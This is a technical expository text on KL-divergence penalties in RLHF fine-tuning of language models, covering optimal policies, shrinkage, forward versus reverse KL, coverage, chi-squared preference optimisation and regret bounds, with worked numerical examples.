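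$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The objective is strictly concave, so no other policy does as well.

In the earlier example, the reference policy gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and A earns a reward of 0 while B earns 1. With $\beta=1$, the weights are 0.8 for A and $0.2e\approx 0.544$ for B, and dividing by their sum gives B a probability of 0.405. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor $e$ becomes $e^{10}\approx 22{,}000$, and B's probability is 0.9998.

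An identity in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) covers every other policy too:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

With $\beta=1$, the best attainable value in the example is $\log Z=0.2954$. The even split has a value of 0.2769, and the shortfall of 0.0185 equals the split's KL divergence from $\pi^*$. The identity therefore involves two KL divergences, one from the reference policy, which is the penalty, and one from $\pi^*$, which training as a whole reduces.

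Developers can't calculate $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible response and, as Rafailov and colleagues note, takes a lot of computation even to estimate. They instead train a network toward $\pi^*$, which it may not reach. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* argues that a network can learn to give one correct answer every time much more easily than it can learn to spread its probability over all the correct answers in the reference policy's proportions. When $\beta$ is small, the penalty for settling on one answer is small too. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, add that developers rarely train to convergence. Their paper applies the penalised formula even to runs with no explicit penalty, on the grounds that such runs usually end close to where they started. That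 may be a reasonable approximation, but it assumes that stopping early has the same effect as a penalty.

### What happens to the log-odds

Dividing $\pi^*(y_1)$ by $\pi^*(y_2)$ removes $Z$. Let $\ell^*$ be the logarithm of this ratio, which is the log-odds of $y_1$ against $y_2$, and let $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ be the same log-odds under the reference policy. Taking logarithms then gives

$$\ell^*=\ell_{\text{ref}}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

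The policy's log-odds are the reference policy's log-odds plus the reward difference divided by $\beta$. In the example with $\beta=1$, B's log-odds rise by 1 from $\log(0.2/0.8)=-1.386$ to −0.386, which again gives a probability of 0.405. Changing the penalty strength $\beta$ rescales only the reward difference and leaves the reference's log-odds unchanged.

A $\beta$ of 2 halves the reward difference, and a $\beta$ of 0.1 multiplies it by ten. Whether the penalty shrinks anything therefore depends on the units of the reward, since doubling both $\beta$ and every reward leaves the policy unchanged. Rewards learned from human comparisons have a natural unit, because under the Bradley–Terry model a difference in reward is the log-odds that a person prefers one response to the other. With an even reference and $\beta=1$, a policy choosing between two responses gives each one as often as people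 prefer it. For example, if one response's reward is one point higher, people prefer it 73% of the time and the policy gives it 73% of the time.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, so only differences in reward matter. Under the best policy, two responses with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had under the reference policy. If one correct solution was a thousand times as probable as another before training, it still is at the optimum. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that lowering $\beta$ does not change this ratio. For the two solutions to become equally probable, the rarer one's reward would have to be higher by $\beta\log 1000$, or about $6.9\beta$.

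*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the penalty into two parts:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=H(\pi)+\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y),$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability. If the reference gives every response the same probability, the last term is a constant and the penalty is purely a bonus for randomness. The paper concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, since every response that the reference policy can give keeps a positive probability. That is a weak guarantee. With $\beta=0.1$ in the example, A keeps a probability of 0.0002. In the other direction the restriction is absolute, because a response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero however high its reward.

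### The reference policy as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. They derive this for $\beta=1$ by supposing that a response $y$ meets some standard with probability $e^{r(y)}$, which requires rewards that are never positive. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of responses that meet the standard:

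$$P(y\mid \text{standard met})=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)}}{P(\text{standard met})}=\pi^*(y).$$

If $r(y)$ is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, one could sample from $\pi^*$ without any training by generating texts from the reference policy and keeping each with the probability that it is inoffensive.

Training approximates this posterior with a network. This is a form of variational inference, and the penalised objective is the lower bound it maximises.

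Korbak and colleagues use this to explain why the penalty is there. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response (or shares it among several that tie), even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They also point to generative distributional control, a method that trains a model toward a target distribution without being equivalent to reinforcement learning and that performs about as well. They attribute the success of penalised training to matching a distribution rather than to maximising reward. This justification differs from shrinkage, which corrects for error in the reward and would be unnecessary if there were none. On Korbak's account the penalty is needed even then, because it defines the distribution that the developer wants.

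The word "posterior" can therefore mislead readers trained in statistics. In ridge regression, the posterior describes uncertainty about coefficients and gives the data more weight as they accumulate. The coin estimate from a catalytic prior also does this, since nine heads in ten tosses gave 0.79 and ninety in a hundred would give 0.88. Korbak's posterior instead describes which response the model will give. It treats the reward as known exactly, and the developer sets the weight of the evidence by choosing $\beta$. If ten times as many comparisons produced the same reward estimates, $\pi^*$ would not change. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives limited guidance on choosing such settings.

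Treating the reward as evidence can also count the same preference twice. Suppose the reference policy already gives B log-odds of 1 because it was trained on text by people with that preference. A reward model trained on comparisons by similar people then gives B a reward lead of 1. With $\beta=1$, these add up to log-odds of 2, so the fine-tuned policy answers B 88% of the time, although people prefer it only 73% of the time.

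### Small moves and the ridge penalty

The connection with ridge regression appears when the policy stays near its starting point. A network computes a score, or logit, for each possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. Let $\Delta z$ be the vector of changes that fine-tuning makes to those logits. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) expands the reverse KL in powers of $\Delta z$. At $\Delta z=0$ the divergence is zero, which is its minimum, so it has no slope there and the leading term is quadratic:

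$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta z^\top F\,\Delta z,\qquad F=\mathrm{diag}(\pi_{\text{ref}})-\pi_{\text{ref}}\pi_{\text{ref}}^\top.$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix of the reference distribution. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes the same expression as half the variance of the logit changes under the reference policy. Raising every logit by the same amount adds no penalty, since it does not change the probabilities. Changing the logits of tokens that the reference policy almost never produces adds very little.

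The same approximation holds for the network's weights $\theta$, starting from $\theta_0$, and *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) derives it. The linear term is the average gradient of the log-probability, which is zero because probabilities add up to 1. This leaves $\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_0)^\top F(\theta-\theta_0)$, where $F$ is now the Fisher matrix for the weights. The forward and reverse divergences agree to second order. *FisherEdit* (2026), a method for changing individual facts in a model, starts from the forward divergence and derives the same kind of penalty, but keeps only the diagonal of the matrix to make it computable.

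For small changes to the weights, the KL penalty is a ridge penalty that shrinks the weights toward their starting values. Ordinary ridge penalises a step of a given length equally in every direction, but the KL penalty penalises steps more heavily the more they change the model's output.

The other half of ridge regression is missing, however. Ridge sets its penalty against a squared error that has a minimum of its own, and the result is an average of the target and the least-squares estimate. Expected reward has no such minimum near the starting point. To a first approximation it is a slope $g$, and maximising $g^\top(\theta-\theta_0)-\tfrac{\beta}{2}(\theta-\theta_0)^\top F(\theta-\theta_0)$ gives

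$$\theta-\theta_0=\tfrac1\beta F^{-1}g.$$

As the penalty weakens, a ridge estimate approaches the least-squares estimate and stops. The step above keeps growing until the approximation fails.

The quadratic approximation can underestimate or overestimate the KL divergence. In the example, it gives $0.08\delta^2$ for a shift of $\delta$ in B's log-odds. With $\beta=5$, the optimum shifts the log-odds by 0.2, and the approximation gives 0.0032 when the true divergence is 0.0035. With $\beta=1$, it gives 0.08 when the true divergence is 0.109. With $\beta=0.1$, it gives 8, but the true divergence is 1.61 and can't exceed $\log 5$, the divergence of a policy that always answers B. The log-odds rule from earlier is exact at any distance. After a shift of $\delta$, shifting B's log-odds slightly further raises the KL divergence by $\delta\,\pi(B)\pi(A)$ per unit of shift, and raises the expected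 reward by the reward difference times $\pi(B)\pi(A)$. The gain in reward therefore equals $\beta$ times the increase in divergence when $\delta$ is the reward difference divided by $\beta$.

The approximation also helps explain a fact that Korbak and colleagues list as unexplained by their Bayesian account. Bai and colleagues observed in 2022 that reward rises during training roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. For small moves along the path of optimal policies, the gain in reward is about $V/\beta$ and the divergence is about $V/(2\beta^2)$, where $V$ is the variance of the reward under the reference policy, so the gain is about $\sqrt{2V}$ times the square root of the divergence. This doesn't explain why the relationship should also hold for larger moves.

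### Reverse and forward KL

Catalytic priors penalise the forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. Putting it into the fine-tuning objective and repeating the derivation gives a different optimum,

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)},$$

in which $\lambda$ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) sets the two solutions side by side. In the example they give B these probabilities:

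| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.234 | 0.236 |
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.447 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 0.922 |

At $\beta=5$ the policy barely moves and the direction of the KL penalty hardly matters, as the quadratic approximation predicts. At $\beta=0.1$ the probability of A is 0.078 under the forward penalty, about 430 times its probability under the reverse penalty. The forward solution also has no simple rule for log-odds, because the ratio of two responses' probabilities depends on $\lambda$ and therefore on the rewards of all the other responses.

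Forward and reverse KL also combine references differently. Suppose one reference policy gives a response probability 0.5, another gives it 0.01, and the developer penalises distance from both equally. With no reward, the reverse penalty produces the normalised geometric mean of the two policies, which gives the response a probability of 0.09. The forward penalty produces the ordinary average, 0.255. Reverse KL averages log-probabilities, so a reference that gives a response a very low probability has a large influence.

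GX-Chen and colleagues find that with a KL penalty in either direction, a weak penalty or equal rewards can produce a target distribution concentrated in one place. In the forward column above, A's probability also goes to zero as $\beta$ does, though more slowly. Researchers often describe reverse KL as mode-seeking, because it concentrates on one cluster of good responses, and forward KL as covering them all, but GX-Chen and colleagues show that this contrast does not carry over to the penalty, which helps to define the target. Lambert applies the contrast to whole training methods, with supervised fine-tuning minimising a forward divergence from its data and reinforcement learning minimising a reverse divergence from $\pi^*$.

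Reversing the penalty would not turn fine-tuning into a catalytic prior either. If a reward replaces the observed outcomes in the objective that Li and Huang describe, the forward penalty gives the quotient above rather than a weighted average.

The distinction has a practical side, because some popular software for reinforcement learning does not apply the penalty that its users intend. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, trace the problem to the way programs estimate the divergence. For a response sampled from the current policy, let $\rho$ be its probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current one. A common estimate is

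$$-\log\rho+\rho-1.$$

The three-term estimate of the penalty equals the reverse KL on average and is less noisy than the logarithm alone. But differentiating it as part of the loss treats the sampled responses as fixed, although changing the policy would also change which responses come up. The gradient of the logarithm then averages to zero. The pull toward the reference comes entirely from the other two terms, which were included only to reduce noise, and their gradient is that of the forward KL. In small simulations, Tang and Munos found that training with this estimate converged to the forward-KL solution (they use the names "forward" and "reverse" the other way round). Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward, as in the older method Rafailov and colleagues describe, avoids the error.

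*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that implementations of GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt, differentiate the problematic estimate. For long responses, the software sums a term for each token over texts that the current policy wrote, and Tang and Munos show that this sum is not the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses. An experiment with "a KL penalty" in GRPO may therefore test something closer to forward KL. The direction may affect results. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL worked better than forward KL for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, and the paper suggests that forward KL kept the policy more random than was useful.

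### One noisy reward, two aims

To see where shrinkage helps, suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often. The better one has a true reward one point higher, but the reward model's estimate of this gap, $\hat d$, has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The penalised policy's log-odds of giving the better response are $\hat d/\beta$.

Suppose first that the aim is to recover the log-odds that the true gap would give at $\beta=1$, which under the Bradley–Terry model would make the policy give each response as often as people prefer it. The right answer is 1, and the mean squared error is

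$$\Big(1-\frac1\beta\Big)^2+\frac1{\beta^2}.$$

This is the formula for the error from shrinking a single measurement toward zero by a factor of $c=1/\beta$, so a penalty above 1 is shrinkage in the exact sense. The left term is squared bias and the right term is variance. The error is 1 at $\beta=1$, and any penalty above 1 lowers it. It falls to 0.5 at $\beta=2$ but rises to 0.625 at $\beta=4$, because between those two values the added bias outweighs the reduction in variance.

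Suppose the aim is to maximise expected true reward. If the worse response earns 0 and the better one earns 1, the expected reward is the probability of giving the better one. Without the penalty, the policy always gives the response with the higher estimated reward, which is the better response unless noise reverses their order. It therefore gives the better response 84% of the time, compared with about 70% for the penalised policy at $\beta=1$.

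| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Mean squared error of the log-odds | Probability of giving the better response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (always the higher estimate) | infinite | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 181 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.56 |

The setting that halves the error of the log-odds lowers expected reward by 22 percentage points relative to no penalty. Dividing $\hat d$ by $\beta$ never changes its sign, so the penalty cannot correct the policy when the reward model scores the wrong response higher. It only makes the choice between the two responses more random.

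This does not depend on the gap being exactly one point. Gu and Koenker (2020), in *Invidious Comparisons*, recount a theorem that Raghu Raj Bahadur proved in 1950. Someone has measurements of several quantities, with normal noise of equal variance, and must divide a fixed weight among the quantities to maximize the weighted average of their true values. Among rules that treat the quantities symmetrically, putting all the weight on the largest measurement is best whatever the true values are. Rules that spread the weight when the measurements are close do worse, and a penalty toward an even reference spreads the weight in this way.

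A third possible aim is to score well on the penalised objective itself, using the true reward. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* defines the shortfall on that objective separately from the shortfall in expected reward, and a bound on one is not a bound on the other. Choosing this aim means valuing closeness to the reference policy in its own right.

### When the reference can raise expected reward

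Shrinkage does correct a different mistake that comes with choosing the option with the highest estimate. That estimate is usually too high, because a lucky error helps an option win. According to figures quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the winning estimate among equally good options is too high by about 0.85 standard deviations of the noise with three options and by about two with thirty. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, describe the same bias in companies that use one set of online experiments both to pick a change and to measure its effect. The essay's remedy, taken from James Smith and Robert Winkler, is to combine each estimate with a prior and rank the options by the results. If all the estimates are equally noisy and share one prior, this makes the forecast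 for the winner less biased but doesn't change the ranking.

Shrinkage can change the ranking of options when some estimates are less reliable than others. A commenter on the essay gives the example of choosing among ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One box is labelled 50, and that label is exact. Each of the other nine labels is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest is 60. These nine labels average about 49 and vary not much more than the dice alone would cause, so a sensible estimate for the box marked 60 is a little under 50. All nine boxes actually hold 45 coins, so the box marked 50 is the best choice.

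The KL penalty does not treat noisy estimates differently in this way, since it divides every reward difference by the same $\beta$. What it can do is favour some responses over others from the start. The most probable response under $\pi^*$ is the one with the highest value of

$$\hat r(y)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y),$$

where $\hat r$ is the estimated reward. An uneven reference takes more off the score of responses that it considers improbable, and Bahadur's theorem no longer applies, because the rule is no longer symmetric.

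Whether that helps depends on what the reference policy has learned. Suppose it gives A with probability 0.8, and on prompts of this kind A is better by an average of 1 point, with a standard deviation of 1 from prompt to prompt. The estimated gap again has noise with a standard deviation of 1. To leave out the effect of sampling, suppose the policy always gives its most probable response. Choosing the response with the higher estimate then scores 0.020 points less per prompt than always answering A. The penalised rule with $\beta=1$, which switches to B only when B's estimated lead exceeds 1.39, scores 0.022 more than always answering A. The reference therefore adds about 0.04 points compared with following the higher estimate. If B is instead better by an average of 1 point, the same reference lowers the score by about 0.32 points on the same comparison.

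Even if the reference policy's probabilities don't indicate which responses are good, the reference can help if it gives low probability to responses whose estimated rewards are least reliable. This is plausible when the reference policy generated the responses that people compared. The reward model then has few examples of the responses that the reference rarely gives, which the penalty discourages most.

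## When the penalty reduces error from limited data

When people judge $n$ responses that the reference policy wrote to a prompt, a response with probability $p$ appears about $np$ times. If each judgement has noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average judgement of that response has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{np}$. With 10,000 samples, a response with probability 0.3 appears about 3,000 times, so its average has a standard error of about 0.02. A response with probability 0.001 appears about ten times, which gives a standard error of about 0.32. A response with probability 0.0001 has a 37% chance of never appearing.

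Language models almost never write the same long response twice, so a reward model has to generalise from similar ones. The calculation then applies to kinds of response rather than individual responses. If ten of the 10,000 samples are poems, the reward model has ten examples from which to learn what people like in a poem.

Most of the theory likewise assumes that the reference policy produced the data.

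### Coverage

The coverage coefficient of a policy $\pi$ measures how well data from the reference policy inform us about it:

$$C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

averaged over prompts. It is 1 for the reference policy and larger for any other. A policy that always gives one response of probability $p$ has a coefficient of $1/p$, so $n/C^\pi$ is $np$, the number of times that response appears in the data. In the earlier example, where the reference gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, the even split has a coefficient of 1.56 and the policy that always answers B has a coefficient of 5. Some papers use the largest value of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ instead of the average, and many call either quantity concentrability.

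The coefficient limits how much a reward model's error can grow when the policy changes. Let $e(y)$ be the error in the estimated reward of response $y$. Averaging $|e|$ over responses from $\pi$ is the same as averaging $|e|\,\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over responses from the reference, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi|e|\le\sqrt{C^\pi}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}.$$

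If the root-mean-square error on the reference's own responses is 0.1, the average error is at most 0.125 under the even split and 0.22 under the policy that always answers B.

A policy can have a lower KL divergence from the reference than another policy but a much higher coverage coefficient. Always answering B has a KL divergence of 1.61 and a coverage coefficient of 5. Suppose the reference gives some response one time in a million, and a policy gives it 5% of the time but keeps all other responses in the same proportions as the reference. Its KL divergence is only 0.49, but its coverage coefficient is about 2,500. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* uses a local coverage condition, which limits the probability ratio only for policies within some KL divergence of the reference. This condition is easier to satisfy than a limit for every policy,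 but in this example a policy with a KL divergence below 0.5 still has a ratio of 50,000.

Guarantees for learning from a fixed dataset differ in which policies the data need to cover. A method that only maximises the estimated reward may settle on any policy whose estimate happens to be too high, so the amount of data it needs depends on the worst-covered policy available. Researchers call this all-policy concentrability. A pessimistic method marks down policies that the data cover poorly, so it can have a guarantee based on single-policy concentrability, where the amount of data needed to match a particular good policy depends only on how well the data cover that policy.

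### Penalising poor coverage directly

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that a KL penalty is too weak to supply this pessimism. They penalise the chi-squared divergence,

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\tfrac12\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1\right)^2=\frac{C^\pi-1}{2},$$

which amounts to penalising the coverage coefficient itself.

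Huang and colleagues' method, chi-squared preference optimisation ($\chi$PO), is a small change to DPO. DPO scores a response by $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. $\chi$PO instead uses $\beta\big(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}+\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)$ and clips the difference between the two responses' scores in each comparison. They keep the logarithm, which corresponds to an ordinary KL penalty, because a chi-squared penalty alone can set a probability to exactly zero, and that breaks the derivation that removes the separate reward model. Their guarantee holds however small the KL part is.

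Let $\mu$ be any policy that the developer would like to match, $\hat\pi$ the policy that $\chi$PO learns, and $J$ the expected true reward, with no penalty subtracted. With high probability, and leaving out constant factors,

$$J(\mu)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\mu}\;+\;\beta\,C^\mu\;+\;\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

$\varepsilon^2$ measures the squared error of the learned reward differences on the reference's own responses, and it falls in proportion to $1/n$. Huang and colleagues call $\beta C^\mu$ the bias and $\varepsilon^2/\beta$ the overoptimisation error. Suppose $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $C^\mu=4$. At $\beta=0.005$, each of the three terms is 0.02, for a total of 0.06. The bias rises to 0.2 if $\beta$ is multiplied by ten, and the overoptimisation error rises to 0.2 if $\beta$ is divided by ten.

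The best penalty strength $\beta$ is $\varepsilon/\sqrt{C^\mu}$, so it should fall as $1/\sqrt n$. It also depends on $C^\mu$, the coverage of a policy that nobody has found yet. Huang and colleagues do not know how to choose $\beta$ from the data, whereas the James–Stein formula computes its shrinkage factor from the data. Setting $\beta$ without knowing the coverage still gives a guarantee, but the error bound then grows with $C^\mu$ rather than its square root.

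The theorem assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, that the network can represent the best penalised policy, and that rewards lie in a limited range, which rules out heavy-tailed reward errors. If that range is $R$, $\varepsilon^2$ contains a factor of $e^{4R}$, which is about 55 when $R=1$ and 485 million when $R=5$. This factor arises because once one response nearly always beats another, further comparisons provide little information about the gap between their rewards. The bound therefore describes how the error scales but would poorly predict the error in a real training run.

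### Where the two errors come from

The proof compares each policy's true value $J$ with its estimated value $\hat J$, measuring both relative to the reference policy because comparisons only reveal differences in reward. Huang and colleagues show that $\hat\pi$ maximises the estimated value minus the penalty. Writing the penalty as $\beta C^\pi$ for simplicity, $\hat J(\mu)-\beta C^\mu$ cannot exceed $\hat J(\hat\pi)-\beta C^{\hat\pi}$, and therefore

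$$J(\mu)-J(\hat\pi)\le\big[J(\mu)-\hat J(\mu)+\beta C^\mu\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)-\beta C^{\hat\pi}\big].$$

The bracketed term for $\mu$ measures how much the method underestimates the value of $\mu$, the policy worth matching. The coverage inequality bounds this term by $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\mu}+\beta C^\mu$, which gives the bias.

The bracket for $\hat\pi$ measures how much the method overvalues the policy it chose, and it is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}-\beta C^{\hat\pi}$. This difference never exceeds $\varepsilon^2/(4\beta)$ for any $\hat\pi$, because the penalty grows in proportion to $C^{\hat\pi}$ while the possible error grows only with $\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}$. The bound therefore holds even if the coverage coefficient is very large, which it could be because errors in the estimated reward influenced the choice of $\hat\pi$.

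A KL penalty doesn't cancel the error in this way. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\beta=0.005$, the method could overvalue the earlier policy, which gives a one-in-a-million response 5% of the time, by as much as 0.5. A penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence subtracts only about 0.002, while a penalty of $\beta C^{\hat\pi}$ subtracts about 12.5.

The result resembles the division of squared error into bias and variance. A stronger penalty raises the bias and lowers the overoptimisation error, and collecting more data at a fixed $\beta$ does not change the bias. However, squared error exactly equals squared bias plus variance, while the theorem gives only an upper limit. The theorem's bias also depends on which policy the developer hopes to match, so it is a hundred times larger for a policy with a coefficient of 100 than for the reference itself. In statistics, bias is measured against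 a single true value. The overoptimisation error limits how much the method overvalues the policy it learned, and the theorem places no limit on estimator variance.

### An example with four responses

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a prompt that has four possible responses and a reference policy that depends on the number of comparisons, $n$. With $n=100$, the reference policy gives a safe response 50% of the time, a poor one 49% of the time, and two rare ones 0.5% of the time each. The true reward is 0.5 for the safe response, 0 for the poor one, 1 for one of the rare responses, and 0 for the other. The reward model is correct except that it can't identify which rare response has the reward of 1.

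A hundred comparisons contain 200 responses, and there is about a 13% chance that neither rare response is among them. Both versions of the reward function then fit the data equally well, and fitting may produce the wrong one. A method can't be expected to find the best response from such data, but a good one should do about as well as always giving the safe response, because that policy has a coverage coefficient of only 2.

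The table shows the loss when the fit is wrong. This loss is the expected true reward of always giving the safe response minus that of the trained policy. The chi-squared columns use only the chi-squared penalty, without the KL term that $\chi$PO adds.

| $\beta$ | KL: probability of the worthless rare response | KL: loss | Chi-squared: probability of the worthless rare response | Chi-squared: loss |
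|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

When $\beta$ is large, both penalties keep the policy too close to the reference, which gives the poor response about half the time. As $\beta$ falls, the KL-penalised policy moves quickly to the worthless rare response. At $\beta=0.1$ it has also lowered the probability of both responses that people compared, the safe one from 0.5 to 0.40 and the poor one from 0.49 to 0.003. Huang and colleagues connect this with DPO's known tendency to make both preferred and rejected responses less likely as training proceeds.

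With a single prompt, a KL penalty with $\beta$ near 0.22 gives a tolerable loss of 0.08, and the smallest achievable loss shrinks as $n$ grows. To rule out every value of $\beta$, Huang and colleagues add a second, equally common prompt on which the safe response earns a small reward, $\log 2/(2\log n)$, and the others earn nothing. The reward model is accurate on this prompt. But a policy will reliably choose the safe response there only if $\beta$ is small compared with that reward, and a KL penalty that weak lets the policy move to the worthless rare response on the original prompt.

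When $n$ is one million, the best KL setting loses about 0.006 per prompt on average, while a chi-squared penalty with $\beta=0.01$ loses less than 0.00001. In general, the KL loss is at least a constant divided by $\log n$ at every $\beta$, while $\chi$PO has a guarantee of order $1/\sqrt n$. The KL loss still goes to zero as $n$ grows. The construction is a worst case in which the rare responses become rarer as $n$ grows, so increasing $n$ changes the problem as well as the amount of data.

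The penalties behave differently because they allow a response's probability to grow by different amounts. If rewards range from 0 to $R$, the best KL-penalised policy can multiply a response's probability by up to about $e^{R/\beta}$, while the limit under $\chi$PO's mixed penalty is about $1+R/\beta$. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the limits are about 22,000 and 11. For a response with a starting probability of 0.005, the first limit is effectively no restriction, but the second keeps the probability below about 6%. The limits differ because, at the optimum, a KL penalty balances the estimated reward against the logarithm of the ratio of the response's new probability to its starting probability, while a chi-squared penalty balances it against the ratio itself.

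### DPO and $\chi$PO on summarisation

Huang and colleagues also compared $\chi$PO with DPO on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with summaries. They started from a one-billion-parameter Pythia model that had already been supervised fine-tuned, and trained it on about 93,000 comparisons. GPT-4o then judged the trained models' summaries of 512 posts against those in the fine-tuning dataset. The table gives the percentage of wins, with standard errors over three random seeds.

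| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | $\chi$PO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

DPO and $\chi$PO perform about equally at the usual setting for DPO, with $\beta=0.05$ and one pass. $\chi$PO degrades much less under a weak penalty or long training, as the theory predicts, although its performance also declined after four passes at the higher $\beta$.

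The experiment does not isolate the effect of the penalty's shape. At the same $\beta$, $\chi$PO's penalty is stronger because it adds an extra term to the KL penalty, and its policies stayed much closer to the reference. DPO with a larger $\beta$ might have avoided some of the decline. Huang and colleagues also changed the method to make training stable. They added two parameters, which they tuned for $\chi$PO in a small search, and in five of the six settings the extra term grew with the fourth root of the probability ratio rather than the ratio itself. They did not vary the amount of preference data, so the experiment provides little evidence about how either method's error falls as data accumulate.

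### Faster learning, measured on the penalised objective

KL penalties look much better when policies are judged by the penalised objective, calculated with the true reward. A policy's shortfall on that objective is $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the best penalised policy. Small reward errors $e(y)$ shift the policy's log-odds between two responses by the difference in their values of $e/\beta$, so the shortfall is about $\mathrm{Var}(e)/(2\beta)$, with the variance taken across responses. Because the shortfall depends on squared errors, it can fall with sample size $n$ as $1/n$ instead of the usual $1/\sqrt n$.

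Suppose the reference model gives two responses equally often, the better one's reward is one point higher, and $\beta=1$. If the reward model estimates the difference as 0.9 or 1.1, the shortfall is about 0.001 in both cases. Doubling the error in the estimate roughly quadruples the shortfall.

The best penalised policy gives the better response 73% of the time. Overestimating that response's lead raises this to 75%, which lowers the penalised objective but increases the true reward. If the true reward is 0 for the worse response and 1 for the better one, even the best penalised policy averages 0.27 less per prompt than a policy that always gives the better response.

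Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proved a fast rate for a policy that learns as it goes. In each round it receives a prompt, gives a response and observes a noisy reward. Regret is the shortfall on the penalised objective, added up over $T$ rounds. With high probability it is at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,d\,\log(NT),$$

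where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $d$ measures how often new data can still surprise the learner. Earlier bounds for this setting grew as $\sqrt T$.

The improvement comes from summing squared errors rather than the errors themselves. After $t$ rounds, the uncertainty about a reward is typically around $1/\sqrt t$. Over 10,000 rounds, these uncertainties sum to about 200, but their squares sum to only about 10. The older proofs dropped the penalty partway through, so they ended up with the larger sum. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for $f$-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) finds the same weakness in analyses of learning from fixed datasets, where the penalty cancels out of the proof and its curvature goes unused.

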